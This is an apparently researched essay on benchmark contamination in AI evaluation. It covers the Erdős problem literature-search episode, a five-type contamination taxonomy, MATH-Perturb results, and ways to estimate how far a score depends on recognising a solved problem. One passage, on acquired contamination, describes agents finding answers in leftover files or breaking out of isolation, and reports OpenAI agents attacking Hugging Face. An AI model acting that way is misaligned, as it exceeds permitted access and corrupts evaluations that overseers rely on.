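*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) begins with two students who both score 92 per cent on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key. An examiner can't tell from the scores which student is which. A model that recognises a disguised problem is often more like a third student, who has no answer key but has studied a worked solution to the same kind of question. This student has earned the mark if the exam tests whether students can apply what they have learned, but the examiner can't use the mark to judge whether the student could have devised the solution.

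Gick and Holyoak made the same distinction in their experiments, which tested whether people could transfer a solution from one subject to another. They kept the answers of students who knew the matching solution from the fortress story, since that was the solution to be transferred. But they discarded the answers of a student who already knew the converging-rays solution to the medical problem and so had no need to transfer one.

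Reliance on retrieval is a practical worry because problems at the frontier of machine learning research often have no published solution. An agent that scores well only by retrieving published methods would fail on those problems, and a benchmark of solved problems would not reveal this weakness. In October 2025 a group of researchers at OpenAI showed how easily people can confuse retrieving a published solution with solving an open problem.

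### The ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website that marks each as open or solved. According to *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026), Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. In such cases he used to search Google for a solution, but this time he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician then working at OpenAI, went on to use ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems listed as open and partial solutions to another eleven.

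eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the announcements became less accurate over time. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI praised GPT-5's literature search and wrote that it had "solved" (his quotation marks) problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then described ten problems that were "listed as open". Finally, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that they had been open for decades.

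Bloom objected that this badly misdescribed what had happened. He explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and that the OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. In a longer explanation quoted by Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, one of the researchers wrote that he had been excited about help with navigating existing knowledge, not about new results.

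The false claim of originality came from Weil. Sawhney says ChatGPT told him that there was a reference. Some critics overcorrected by blaming the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had scraped answers from the internet and passed them off as its own.

The search itself was useful because solutions to minor Erdős problems are easy to lose. They rarely merit a paper of their own, and later authors seldom cite them. Howlett reports that Google's Gemini found the solution to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose author had not realised that the remark solved the problem. A search for Erdős's name or wording would probably have missed it, although nobody had disguised the problem on purpose. Finding the remark required recognising the same question in different words, the skill that Chi and colleagues found in experienced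 physicists. Terence Tao, another mathematician, considers literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, according to The Decoder.

By February 2026, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly through literature search. But Howlett reports that in at least two cases a language model produced an original and valid proof with little human input. Physics World describes a later case, problem 1196, which a person solved by prompting a language model directly. The same kind of system can therefore find existing solutions or produce new ones, and telling which it did requires checking each solution against the literature.

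Such a check can fail. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 652 unsolved problems among the 1,217 on Bloom's site, and presumably some of these have solutions that nobody has noticed. To avoid this uncertainty, First Proof, a challenge in early 2026, used ten problems whose solutions its organisers had found but not published. The organisers also tested the problems on language models beforehand to make sure that no answers were in the training data. Within days somebody found a partial proof of one problem in an archived copy of the personal website of Martin Hairer, the mathematician who had contributed the problem. If Hairer could overlook his own partial proof, a benchmark builder can hardly be certain that a problem has no public solution.

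### Degrees of prior exposure

"The model has seen it before" can mean anything from having read the answers to having read a textbook on the subject. For the scalar-coupling competition, the strongest form of exposure would be to the test molecules with their correct constants.

A rephrased item can help almost as much. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang and colleagues rewrote the questions of three widely used benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM-8k (school mathematics problems). They report that models trained on the rewritten questions reached the level of GPT-4, then the leading model. Angulo and colleagues note that one of these models had only 13 billion parameters. Developers often clean their training data by searching for runs of words that also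 occur in a benchmark, but this method misses rephrased questions. It also wrongly flags some questions as copies, since two different multiple-choice questions can have the same set of options.

A benchmark item's close neighbours, which share its pattern but ask something else, are one step further away. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) found many "semantic duplicates" of benchmark questions (the same content in different words) in the training data of the open model Olmo 3, although its developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. They then trained models on a realistic number of these duplicates and tested them on other questions from the same benchmark, whose duplicates they had left out. Accuracy still rose by a statistically significant amount.

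In controlled experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in the form of stories, by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a control benchmark stayed flat. They call the effect "shallow generalization", because a general improvement in reasoning should have raised the control scores too. Training on duplicates of MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks, did also raise scores on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. The models may have become somewhat better programmers, or the two benchmarks may simply resemble each other.

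The method is further away still. An example is a winner's account of the graph network that predicted the coupling constants. The most distant kind of knowledge is general technique, such as knowing that neural networks can work on graphs or that averaging several models tends to help. Every competent researcher has this knowledge, so a test that ruled out anyone who had it would rule out every possible solver.

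These degrees of exposure form a continuous scale, and nothing in the scale itself says where contamination begins.

### Contamination relative to a claim

Angulo and colleagues judge contamination by what the tester claims. Under their rule, prior access to information is contamination only when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the claimed ability, so the same access can contaminate one claim but not another.

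In the Erdős episode, for example, Bubeck and Weil made different claims about the same GPT-5 output. Bubeck's claim was about literature search, which can only succeed if there is something to find, so the existence of published solutions did not undermine it. But most people read Weil's post as a claim about solving open problems, and the published solutions refuted that claim.

Angulo and colleagues also sort contamination into five types, according to which remedies fail against each.

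| Type | What reaches the model | A remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | The test item, in any form | Keep the item private |
| Derivative | The material from which someone wrote the item | Control the sources, or require the solver to combine several |
| Temporal | The later outcome that the item asks the model to predict | Ask about outcomes still unknown when training ended |
| Distributional | The general pattern of the items | Vary the items while keeping the ability they test |
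| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | Isolate the system and review its records |

Angulo and colleagues' central point is that a private test set protects only against direct exposure. They call exposure direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it, and derivative otherwise. Exposure to a disguised competition seems to be derivative, because the model would still have read about the original competition even if the builder had kept the steel-frame version private. They consider a benchmark of this kind contaminated from the moment it is created, but under their own rule this can hold only for claims that the exposure undermines.

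Acquired contamination differs from the other kinds because it belongs to a single run rather than to the benchmark. An agent may find the answer in a leftover file, look it up on the web, or break out of its isolated environment to reach it. Isolation failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though accounts differ on whether the agents reached an answer key.

The taxonomy is new, and people do not yet apply it consistently. Two outside coders used it to judge what 29 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports disclosed. Their agreement on the separate questions ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of the zeros arose because almost no document mentioned the type of contamination in question, which lowers this measure even when coders agree. The coders did disagree about acquired contamination, often about whether that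 type applied. Angulo and colleagues have since tightened their definitions but have not tested the new ones.

### Three claims about one competition

Suppose an agent does well on the disguised scalar-coupling competition by using a graph network. A tester could claim that the result demonstrates engineering, the application of known methods, or invention. The table shows how the rule applies to each of these three claims.

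| What the model met in training | Engineering | Applying known methods | Inventing methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The test answers, in any wording | Contaminates | Contaminates | Contaminates |
| Similar competitions with solutions | Only if the agent can reuse the code | Usually harmless | Usually contaminates |
| The winning method | Harmless | Depends on how the agent came to choose it | Contaminates |
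| General technique | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

Engineering here means turning an idea into a working program that trains within the time limit and produces valid predictions. A test can still measure this skill when the agent already knows the winning method. The tester could even print the method in the task description, as PaperBench gives its agents the paper they must replicate. Disguising the problem then has little purpose, except perhaps to stop the agent from recalling finished code. Engineering is worth measuring separately because many agents in MLE-bench failed to produce a valid submission.

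If the claim is that an agent can apply known methods, recognition is the ability being tested. Given pairs of points with distances between them, the agent should recognise a graph and think of methods for graphs, which it must have learned before. But it could also choose the same method because a file name reminded it of the competition and it recalled what the winners used. It couldn't do this with new data from a real laboratory, where there would be no winners to recall. The score would then overstate how well the agent chooses methods, even though it was fair for the agent to know every method it used.

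This is how the undergraduates sorted physics problems, and it happened to give the right answer. A disguise can help here by removing names and giveaway details, so that the solver can't rely on them but can still recognise the problem by its structure. Such a disguise is meant to make the solver recognise the problem for the right reasons, so the builder need not worry that the published solution still works.

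Recognition weakens claims about invention the most. If the agent has read about the winning method and recognises the problem, its use of the method is no evidence that it could have invented it. Close copies are worse in this respect because, by the translation argument, a solver that sees the translation has nothing left to invent.

Invention can still begin with a known solution. Gick and Holyoak introduced their study as research on where new ideas come from. A doctor who thought of converging rays after reading military history, without a hint, would deserve credit for an idea new to medicine. She would have had to notice a distant similarity and think of sending the rays along many paths, which the problem does not mention. So someone who has seen a distant analogue can still claim to have invented a solution. How distant the analogue must be is a matter of judgment, but it is not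 distant at all when a benchmark only renames the parts of a solved problem.

### Can a tester relabel any result?

One objection to defining contamination relative to a claim is that testers can change the claim to fit the evidence. They can say the agent invented the winning method if nobody finds prior exposure, and that the benchmark was only meant to test applying known methods if a critic shows the agent already knew it. No discovery about the training data can then count against the benchmark.

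Testers have to state which ability they are claiming to measure before they see the scores. Angulo and colleagues set no universal threshold for distributional contamination, because the right threshold depends on that ability. Their procedure requires testers to choose, before scoring, a family of changes that preserve the ability, such as new names or altered numbers, and then report results with and without those changes. Committing in advance prevents testers from deciding afterwards that an inconvenient change was testing something else.

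They followed the same discipline in their own audit, registering three hypotheses before any coding. Only one was supported, and their main comparison between kinds of document showed the opposite of what they had predicted. Without the registration, they could have presented that result as the one they expected.

Fixing the claim in advance doesn't help if the claim is too broad. A tester who registers "research ability" has excluded nothing, because the term covers engineering, application and invention. The tester would need to register a narrower claim and specify which kinds of prior exposure would defeat it. For the steel frames, the tester might write that the agent will choose a suitable known method from the data alone, and that evidence that it identified the CHAMPS competition will count against the result. A graph network would then count as a success if the agent's working shows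 that it reasoned from the distances, but the tester could not later describe it as an invention.

Readers may still draw the stronger conclusion themselves. Sellke accurately described the problems as "listed as open", but they were called unsolved in the next post.

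## Which changes do stop the published solution from working?

To claim that an agent can invent methods, a tester needs a task on which the published method fails. Rewording cannot produce such a task, because a solver who recognises the source problem can translate the old solution. The builder has to change something the solution depends on and make sure the changed task can still be solved.

### How to break the structure

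A method works because its task meets certain premises, so a builder can proceed in four steps:

1. List the premises of the published solution.
2. Change the task so that one premise no longer holds.
3. Run the published solution on the changed task and check that it now does badly.
4. Check that some other solution does well.

Step 3 is necessary because a method may keep working after one of its premises fails. For example, the rule for predicting a parcel's type from its weight assumes misprint rates of 0.8 and 0.4 at every weight. If the rates for heavy parcels were 0.82 and 0.41, the correct cut-off for those parcels would be 0.615 instead of 0.6. The old rule would be wrong in theory but still produce the same prediction as the correct rule for nearly every parcel.

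Without step 4, the builder may create a task that nobody can do, and every agent's failure on it would be uninformative. In the scalar-coupling competition, deleting the atoms' positions would stop the graph network from working. But the coupling constants depend on those positions, so probably no other method could predict them accurately either.

Testing the agent on much larger molecules than it learned from would be more promising, since most machine learning methods assume that the training and test molecules are alike. The builder would then have to calculate the correct constants for the new molecules, which is slow, and the old leaderboard would no longer apply. The builder would therefore lose most of the savings from reusing a finished competition.

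### Misprinted stamps without the misprint rates

Suppose the builder withholds the two misprint rates and again asks what share of the parcels is really type 1, given that 52 per cent carry a "1". The published formula needs those rates, so the change passes step 3. It fails step 4, because different shares now fit the same observation:

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52

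The true share could be 30 per cent with rates of 0.8 and 0.4, 40 per cent with rates of 0.7 and 0.4, or even 90 per cent with rates of 0.55 and 0.25. A larger batch would measure the 52 per cent more precisely but would not show which share is correct. An agent that answered "30 per cent" would have guessed or remembered the number, and a tester who used the old answer key would give it full marks.

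The builder can make the task solvable again by having the machine stamp each parcel three times, with independent errors. Let m₁ be the probability that a given stamp is a "1", m₂ the probability that two given stamps on the same parcel are both "1", and m₃ the probability that all three are. The two explanations now predict different data.

| True share and rates | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
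| 30%, with 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.304 | 0.1984 |
| 40%, with 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.292 | 0.1756 |

Two stamps per parcel would not be enough. They would rule out the 40 per cent explanation, but a share of 50 per cent with rates of about 0.703 and 0.337 would give the same m₁ and m₂ as the true share and rates.

With three stamps, the solver can work out the rates. Call them a and b, and let s be their sum and r their product. Then a and b are the two solutions of x² = sx − r, and multiplying by x gives x³ = sx² − rx. Both equations hold for each type of parcel, so they also hold on average over the batch:

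m₂ = s·m₁ − r

m₃ = s·m₂ − r·m₁

Substituting 0.52, 0.304 and 0.1984 gives s = 1.2 and r = 0.32, so the rates are 0.8 and 0.4. The old correction then gives 30 per cent, as before.

One ambiguity remains, because the data would look the same if 70 per cent of the parcels were type 1 and the machine stamped "1" on 40 per cent of those and 80 per cent of the others. To resolve it, the builder has to add a fact, for instance that type-1 parcels are more likely to get a "1".

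The new method also assumes that the errors are independent. If the second and third stamps copied the first, m₁, m₂ and m₃ would all be 0.52. The equations would then give rates of 1 and 0, and the solver would conclude that the machine never makes mistakes. Even with independent errors, the estimate is less precise. Its standard error for 10,000 parcels is about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.25 when the solver knew the rates and had only one stamp per parcel.

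The three-stamp task passes all four steps but has a published solution. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with several observers who judge the same cases and make errors at unknown rates. Its method starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses the rates to improve the guess, and repeats. Machine learning researchers use it to combine labels from several paid workers. A solver who sees that the three stamps are like three observers can apply the method directly.

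Other repairs make the original solution work again. For example, the builder could let the solver open a few hundred parcels and see their true types. The solver would then estimate the misprint rates from those parcels and put them into the old formula.

So the builder also has to look for published solutions to the changed problem. This search can miss some, as happened with the Erdős problems, and it is harder than checking the source problem, whose solutions the builder already knows. The change would still stop a solver who had memorised only the correction formula. A solver who succeeded would have shown that they could find a suitable method for a problem with no rates given, but not that they could invent one.

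### Competition problems with a changed method

Test builders have distinguished these two kinds of change for several years. DS-1000, a 2022 benchmark by Lai and colleagues, contains altered versions of data-science programming questions from Stack Overflow. A "surface" change left the reference solution unchanged, while a "semantic" change required a different solution of about the same difficulty.

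*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied both kinds of change to the same mathematics problems. It used 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a dataset of American high school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, making as few edits as possible. The simple change kept the method but altered the answer, usually by changing the numbers. The hard change made the original method stop working, for example by removing a symmetry it relied on. A second person checked every answer.

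In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Because order now matters, there are 720 possible choices, of which 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned that the three must be sitting together, reused the original calculation, and answered 1/12.

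All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

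The simple change made no real difference to o1-mini's results, as one would expect if the model had learned the methods and not just the answers. After the hard change, it solved 44 fewer of the 279 problems.

Models made some of these errors because they recognised the source problem but missed the change. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimated that memorisation caused 40 per cent of o1-mini's and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In these cases the model assumed that an original condition still held, used the old technique without checking whether it was suitable, or answered the original question. For instance, when a problem asked for the smallest number that satisfied an equation, o1-mini sometimes listed every such number, as the original problem had required. GPT-4o similarly applied the ordinary rule to inverted graph colouring, although the old method would have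 worked in that case after translation.

On 56 problems, o1-mini got an easier version right and the hard version wrong. If memorisation caused 40 per cent of those errors, it would account for about 22 problems, or 8 of the 16 points that o1-mini lost. This estimate is very rough because, with only 20 inspected cases, the true share could easily be anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent.

The rest of the drop may occur simply because the hard versions are more difficult. Huang and colleagues told the students to write problems that need deeper understanding and more difficult techniques. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects that this mixes up the difficulty of a problem with the kind of change made to it. A student who had never seen the originals would presumably also do worse on the hard versions.

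### How much is the old solution still worth?

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues largely avoids this objection. Before asking the model to solve a changed problem, they put a worked solution in the prompt, either to the source problem or to a random problem from the same branch of mathematics. The changed problems were the same in both conditions, so the difference in performance shows how much the source solution helps.

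| Model | Simple change: random solution | Simple change: source solution | Hard change: random solution | Hard change: source solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 92.8 | 95.0 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.0 | 88.2 | 52.0 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 63.1 | 77.1 | 37.3 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.4 | 83.2 | 40.9 | 49.5 |

The source solution raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by about 21 points after a simple change and 9 after a hard one. It raised GPT-4o's score by 14 and 6 points. For both models, the solution helped less than half as much after a hard change, but it still helped, presumably because it contained useful facts and partial steps. A builder who runs only the complete published method in step 3 would miss this remaining help.

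The source solution had little overall effect on o1-mini, which may have known these methods already. With the solution, o1-mini got 24 hard problems right that it had got wrong without one, and 24 wrong that it had got right. Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to models copying an unsuitable method. Some of the switches must be chance, though, because the same model can give different answers to the same problem. For example, o1-mini solved the problem about the smallest number in 15 of 20 attempts.

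Huang and colleagues did not give these models a code interpreter, because they found that a program could solve many of the problems by trying all the possibilities. A machine learning agent almost always has a code interpreter. A change that stops an elegant published argument from working may therefore leave the agent with an even simpler way to the answer, so the builder has to run such generic methods on the changed problem too.

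### Newer models

The models in these experiments are from 2024. Huang and colleagues later added models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to their leaderboard, but nobody seems to have published results on the hard versions for the leading models of 2026. The original problems are now too easy to separate strong models. On Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard for a subset of the MATH dataset, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in January 2026 with 96.4 per cent, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on it.

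Related tests of GPT-5 suggest that the two kinds of change still have different effects. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) varies the language of mathematics problems, and GPT-5 scored 97.7 per cent on the originals and 96.9 per cent on the variants. *RIDE* (2025) rewrites problems to make them harder, which lowered the scores of most models, including GPT-5. The average model lost 21.7 per cent of its score. The two experiments used different problems, and, as with MATH-Perturb, it is unclear whether the models lost the method or just found the harder rewrites more difficult.

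### Giving the published solution away

A benchmark builder can also give the agent the published solution. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks, and in each the agent must design a better version of one component of a machine learning system, such as an optimiser or a training objective. The agent receives complete code for the existing methods, including the strongest one that the researchers could reproduce. Remembering that method gives the agent no advantage, because it already has the code.

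On each performance measure, the worst of these existing methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. Lyu and colleagues hold constant the training conditions that the methods share and cap the size of the agent's model, so the agent can't raise its score by training longer or building a bigger network. They also test each submission in at least three settings.

| Method or agent | Average score |
| --- | --- |
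| Best existing methods | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 23.2 |

(The best existing methods average less than 50 because the winner on one measure or in one setting is often not the winner on another.)

An agent that resubmitted the best existing method unchanged would have scored about 42.6 and beaten all five models. An agent can therefore score well on this benchmark by recalling a published method, but it cannot improve on the reference result that way. Below that result, a higher score need not mean that the agent invented more. Lyu and colleagues found that agents tended to score higher when their code resembled the stronger existing methods, most clearly for the three lowest-ranked models. Experts who read the submissions reported that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been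 shown and presented the result as new.

Beating every supplied method would be better evidence of invention, but an agent could still do it with a published method that is missing from the task. The researchers may have been unable to reproduce that method, or it may have appeared after they built the benchmark. They switched off web search, but a model can still use a method it remembers. Giving agents a search tool or detailed explanations from the source papers generally raised scores only modestly, so lack of knowledge was evidently not the main obstacle for these models. A stronger model might do more with the same knowledge, so this may soon change.

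The benchmark also takes a long time to run, about 705 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, for all 140 tasks, or 99 hours for a 30-task version. Before accepting a task, Lyu and colleagues also had to show that every existing method reached its published performance inside the task's code.

### Recent competitions

Testers who don't want to supply the solution can choose problems too recent for much about them to be in the training data. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven research competitions held at conferences between 2022 and 2024. On its scale, the organisers' starting method scores 0 and the best human entry scores 100. The best agent, which ran Google's gemini-exp-1206, averaged 9.3, counting the best of eight attempts at each task. It scored 43.1 on rainfall prediction and averaged 3.7 on the other six tasks.

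Zhang and colleagues note that the winning teams' code may not be public, which makes it less likely that a model has trained on it. But most such competitions require the top teams to write reports on their solutions, and a model could learn the winning method from a report and write the code itself. The lack of public code is therefore better evidence that a model did the engineering itself than that it invented the method.

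The winning teams' reports may not have mattered much in 2025. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from those reports and from leading papers, its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5. With so few tasks, this is probably not a real decline, but the ideas clearly didn't bring GPT-4o close to the human entries. It apparently lacked the skill to carry them out, and a better engineer could get much more from the same reports.

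Running costs are modest, since each attempt uses one graphics processor for at most five hours, or ten for rainfall prediction. Keeping the problems recent is harder, because a competition from 2024 is no longer new to a model trained in 2026. Zhang and colleagues therefore plan to add new competitions and retire old ones. Few competitions qualify, because the task must require a new method and the data and scoring code must be public. The builders must also rewrite each competition's code into a common format.

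### Unpublished questions

The most direct way to avoid a published solution is to use a question whose answer nobody has published. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained two such questions from researchers who had submitted papers to the machine learning conference NeurIPS. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a tabular model was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional GPU credit, and full web access.

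Authors from the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions. They gave 2 out of 6 to the paper on personas and 1 out of 6 to the other, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help, and had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and spent much of the remaining time defending weaker results. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tried on one of the questions, failed in similar ways.

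The agents could not have looked up or memorised the authors' findings, but they could still use published methods. The grader of the second paper found no original positive contribution in it and considered it a repetition of earlier work. Somebody who had spent months on the question was well placed to notice this, but an automatic score might not have reflected it.

The need for this expertise is also the main drawback. Each test needs authors willing to share unpublished work and spend days on a review, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The graders knew an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Questions are also hard to reuse. The original paper on personas is now public, so a tester who gives its question to a later model will be setting a solved problem.

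## What can a score on a disguised task show?

Unpublished questions take a lot of resources to produce, so testers will probably go on disguising solved problems. A single score on such a task doesn't show whether the agent reused the published solution or solved the task on its own. To find out, the tester has to run the agent on other versions of the task and compare the results.

### A formula with three unknowns

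The formula below is only an illustration and comes from no published study. Let r be the chance that the agent recognises the source problem, a its success rate when it does, and u its success rate when it doesn't. Then

score = r·a + (1 − r)·u.

Suppose an agent solves 55 per cent of a set of disguised tasks. It may recognise half of them, solving 90 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55). Or it may recognise none of them and solve 55 per cent without help from any published solution. On problems that nobody has solved before, the first agent would solve about 20 per cent and the second about 55 per cent.

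The tester can find r by estimating a and u separately. A told condition, in which the tester tells the agent which problem lies behind the disguise, estimates a. A variant of matched difficulty on which the published solution fails estimates u. If these runs give 0.9 and 0.2, then

r = (score − u) / (a − u) = 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5.

The told condition has to use the disguised task, because the disguised wording may make the task harder even when the agent knows the source. Suppose the agent solves 90 per cent of the tasks in their original wording but only 80 per cent in disguise after being told the source. Then a is 0.8, and r rises to 0.35/0.6, or about 0.58. This estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.40 to 0.77 if each run has 100 independent attempts.

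Some testers won't need r. Recognition adds r(a − u) to the score. This equals the score minus u, which is 35 points here. A tester who only wants to know how the agent would do without recognition can skip the told condition and put the effort into measuring u.

The formula assumes that recognition is all or nothing, but an agent may notice the type of problem without identifying the source. It also assumes that all tasks are alike, but an agent is more likely to recognise famous ones. Suppose 50 of 100 tasks are famous, the other 50 are obscure, and the agent recognises exactly the famous ones. It solves 45 famous tasks and 10 obscure ones, again a total of 55. When told every source, it solves 45 famous tasks and 25 obscure ones, so the tester sets a at 0.7. On variants for which the published solutions fail, it solves 20 famous tasks and 10 obscure ones, so the tester sets u at 0.3. The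 formula then gives r = 0.25/0.4, or about 0.63, although the agent recognised only half of the tasks.

### Comparing four runs

The table shows invented results for an agent with the same tools and time limit throughout. The version with broken structure has the same kind of wording as the disguised one.

| Original | Disguised | Told the source | Structure broken | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
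| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | The agent saw through the disguise nearly every time. |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The agent doesn't need the published solution, or the change failed to break it. |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | The disguise worked, and the original score depended on recognition. |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Knowing the source doesn't help, perhaps because the agent can't translate the solution or the wording makes every step harder. |
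| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.2 | The agent recognised somewhat more than half of the tasks, and the wording also cost it some points. |

An unchanged score therefore has at least two explanations. If a disguise lowers the chance of recognition from r₀ to r and has no other effect, the score falls by (r₀ − r)(a − u). This drop is zero if the disguise hid nothing (r = r₀) or if the agent does equally well without recognition (a = u). GPT-4o's nearly unchanged medal rate on MLE-bench fits both explanations, because the experiment supplied only the first two columns.

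*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) has the same gap. Models had to work out the successive states of 35 games from formal descriptions of the rules. Scores fell only mildly when the researchers replaced the symbols in the rules with placeholder terms, dictionary words or random strings. They infer that the models had not needed earlier exposure to similar descriptions. But the rules themselves were intact, and a model might recognise a game from those. The inference is still plausible here, because following given rules for a few steps doesn't require a published method, so a and u would be nearly equal.

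Models scored higher with random strings than with placeholders such as "term1" and "term2". The researchers think the models confused the placeholders because they look so similar. If so, part of the small drop came from this confusion rather than from hiding the games.

Large drops are just as hard to interpret. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models answered 100 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, in their original form and with indirect wording. Accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The researchers link these larger drops to the high contamination that a separate text search found in the two subjects. However, legal questions often depend on exact terms, and a question that avoids those terms may be harder. Giving the models the indirect question together with the missing terms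 would help separate the effect of contamination from that of added difficulty.

A disguise can also raise the score. Duchnowski and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write programs that passed graph colouring problems to an exact solver. It solved 14.0 per cent of the problems in textbook wording and an average of 34.7 per cent when they were written as everyday stories. Either recognising the problem lowered this model's success rate, so that a was below u, or the textbook wording caused some other difficulty.

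### Familiar wording can mislead the agent

The estimate of u is easy to spoil, because an agent may recognise the source problem in a task that no longer has its structure. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with a small edit to each. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Seeing that they can never all end up the same colour takes a short proof. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon.

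Malek and colleagues also wrote versions of 64 of the trivial puzzles that kept the logic but changed the setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models tested on these puzzles.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial, familiar wording | Trivial, new wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
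| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models did better on the trivial puzzles when the wording was new. The familiar wording led them to reuse parts of a solution that no longer applied. The formula has no term for this kind of false recognition, and a tester who used the familiar wording would set u too low and r too high. In the earlier example, correcting u from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers r from 0.58 to 0.5. (The trivial puzzles are easier than the originals by design, so their scores show the effect of wording but are not themselves good estimates of u.)

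Newer models still make this mistake. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports average accuracy of 84.9 per cent on genuine riddles and 50.7 per cent on questions that look like riddles but call for a different approach. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach on the large majority of the look-alikes, but every other model still searched for an inventive answer on more than a third. The 34-point drop does not by itself show that the models could not do the plainer reasoning, because many of them did not attempt it.

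### What a hint adds when there is nothing to recall

The told condition has a similar weakness, because information about the source can help an agent that has never seen the published solution. For example, an agent that learns that the steel frames are really molecules can use its general knowledge of chemistry.

*How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (Zhou, Wadekar and Zaldarriaga, 2026) measured the effect of hints on a problem whose solution the agents could not recall, because it was not publicly available at the time. The agents had to find a formula, called the hydrotope, for how strongly waves on deep water interact. Different polynomials give this strength in different regions of the possible frequencies, much as |x − y| equals x − y when x is larger and y − x when y is larger. The agents had a program that calculates the exact value for any allowed set of frequencies, and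 they had to find one formula that covers every region and any number of waves.

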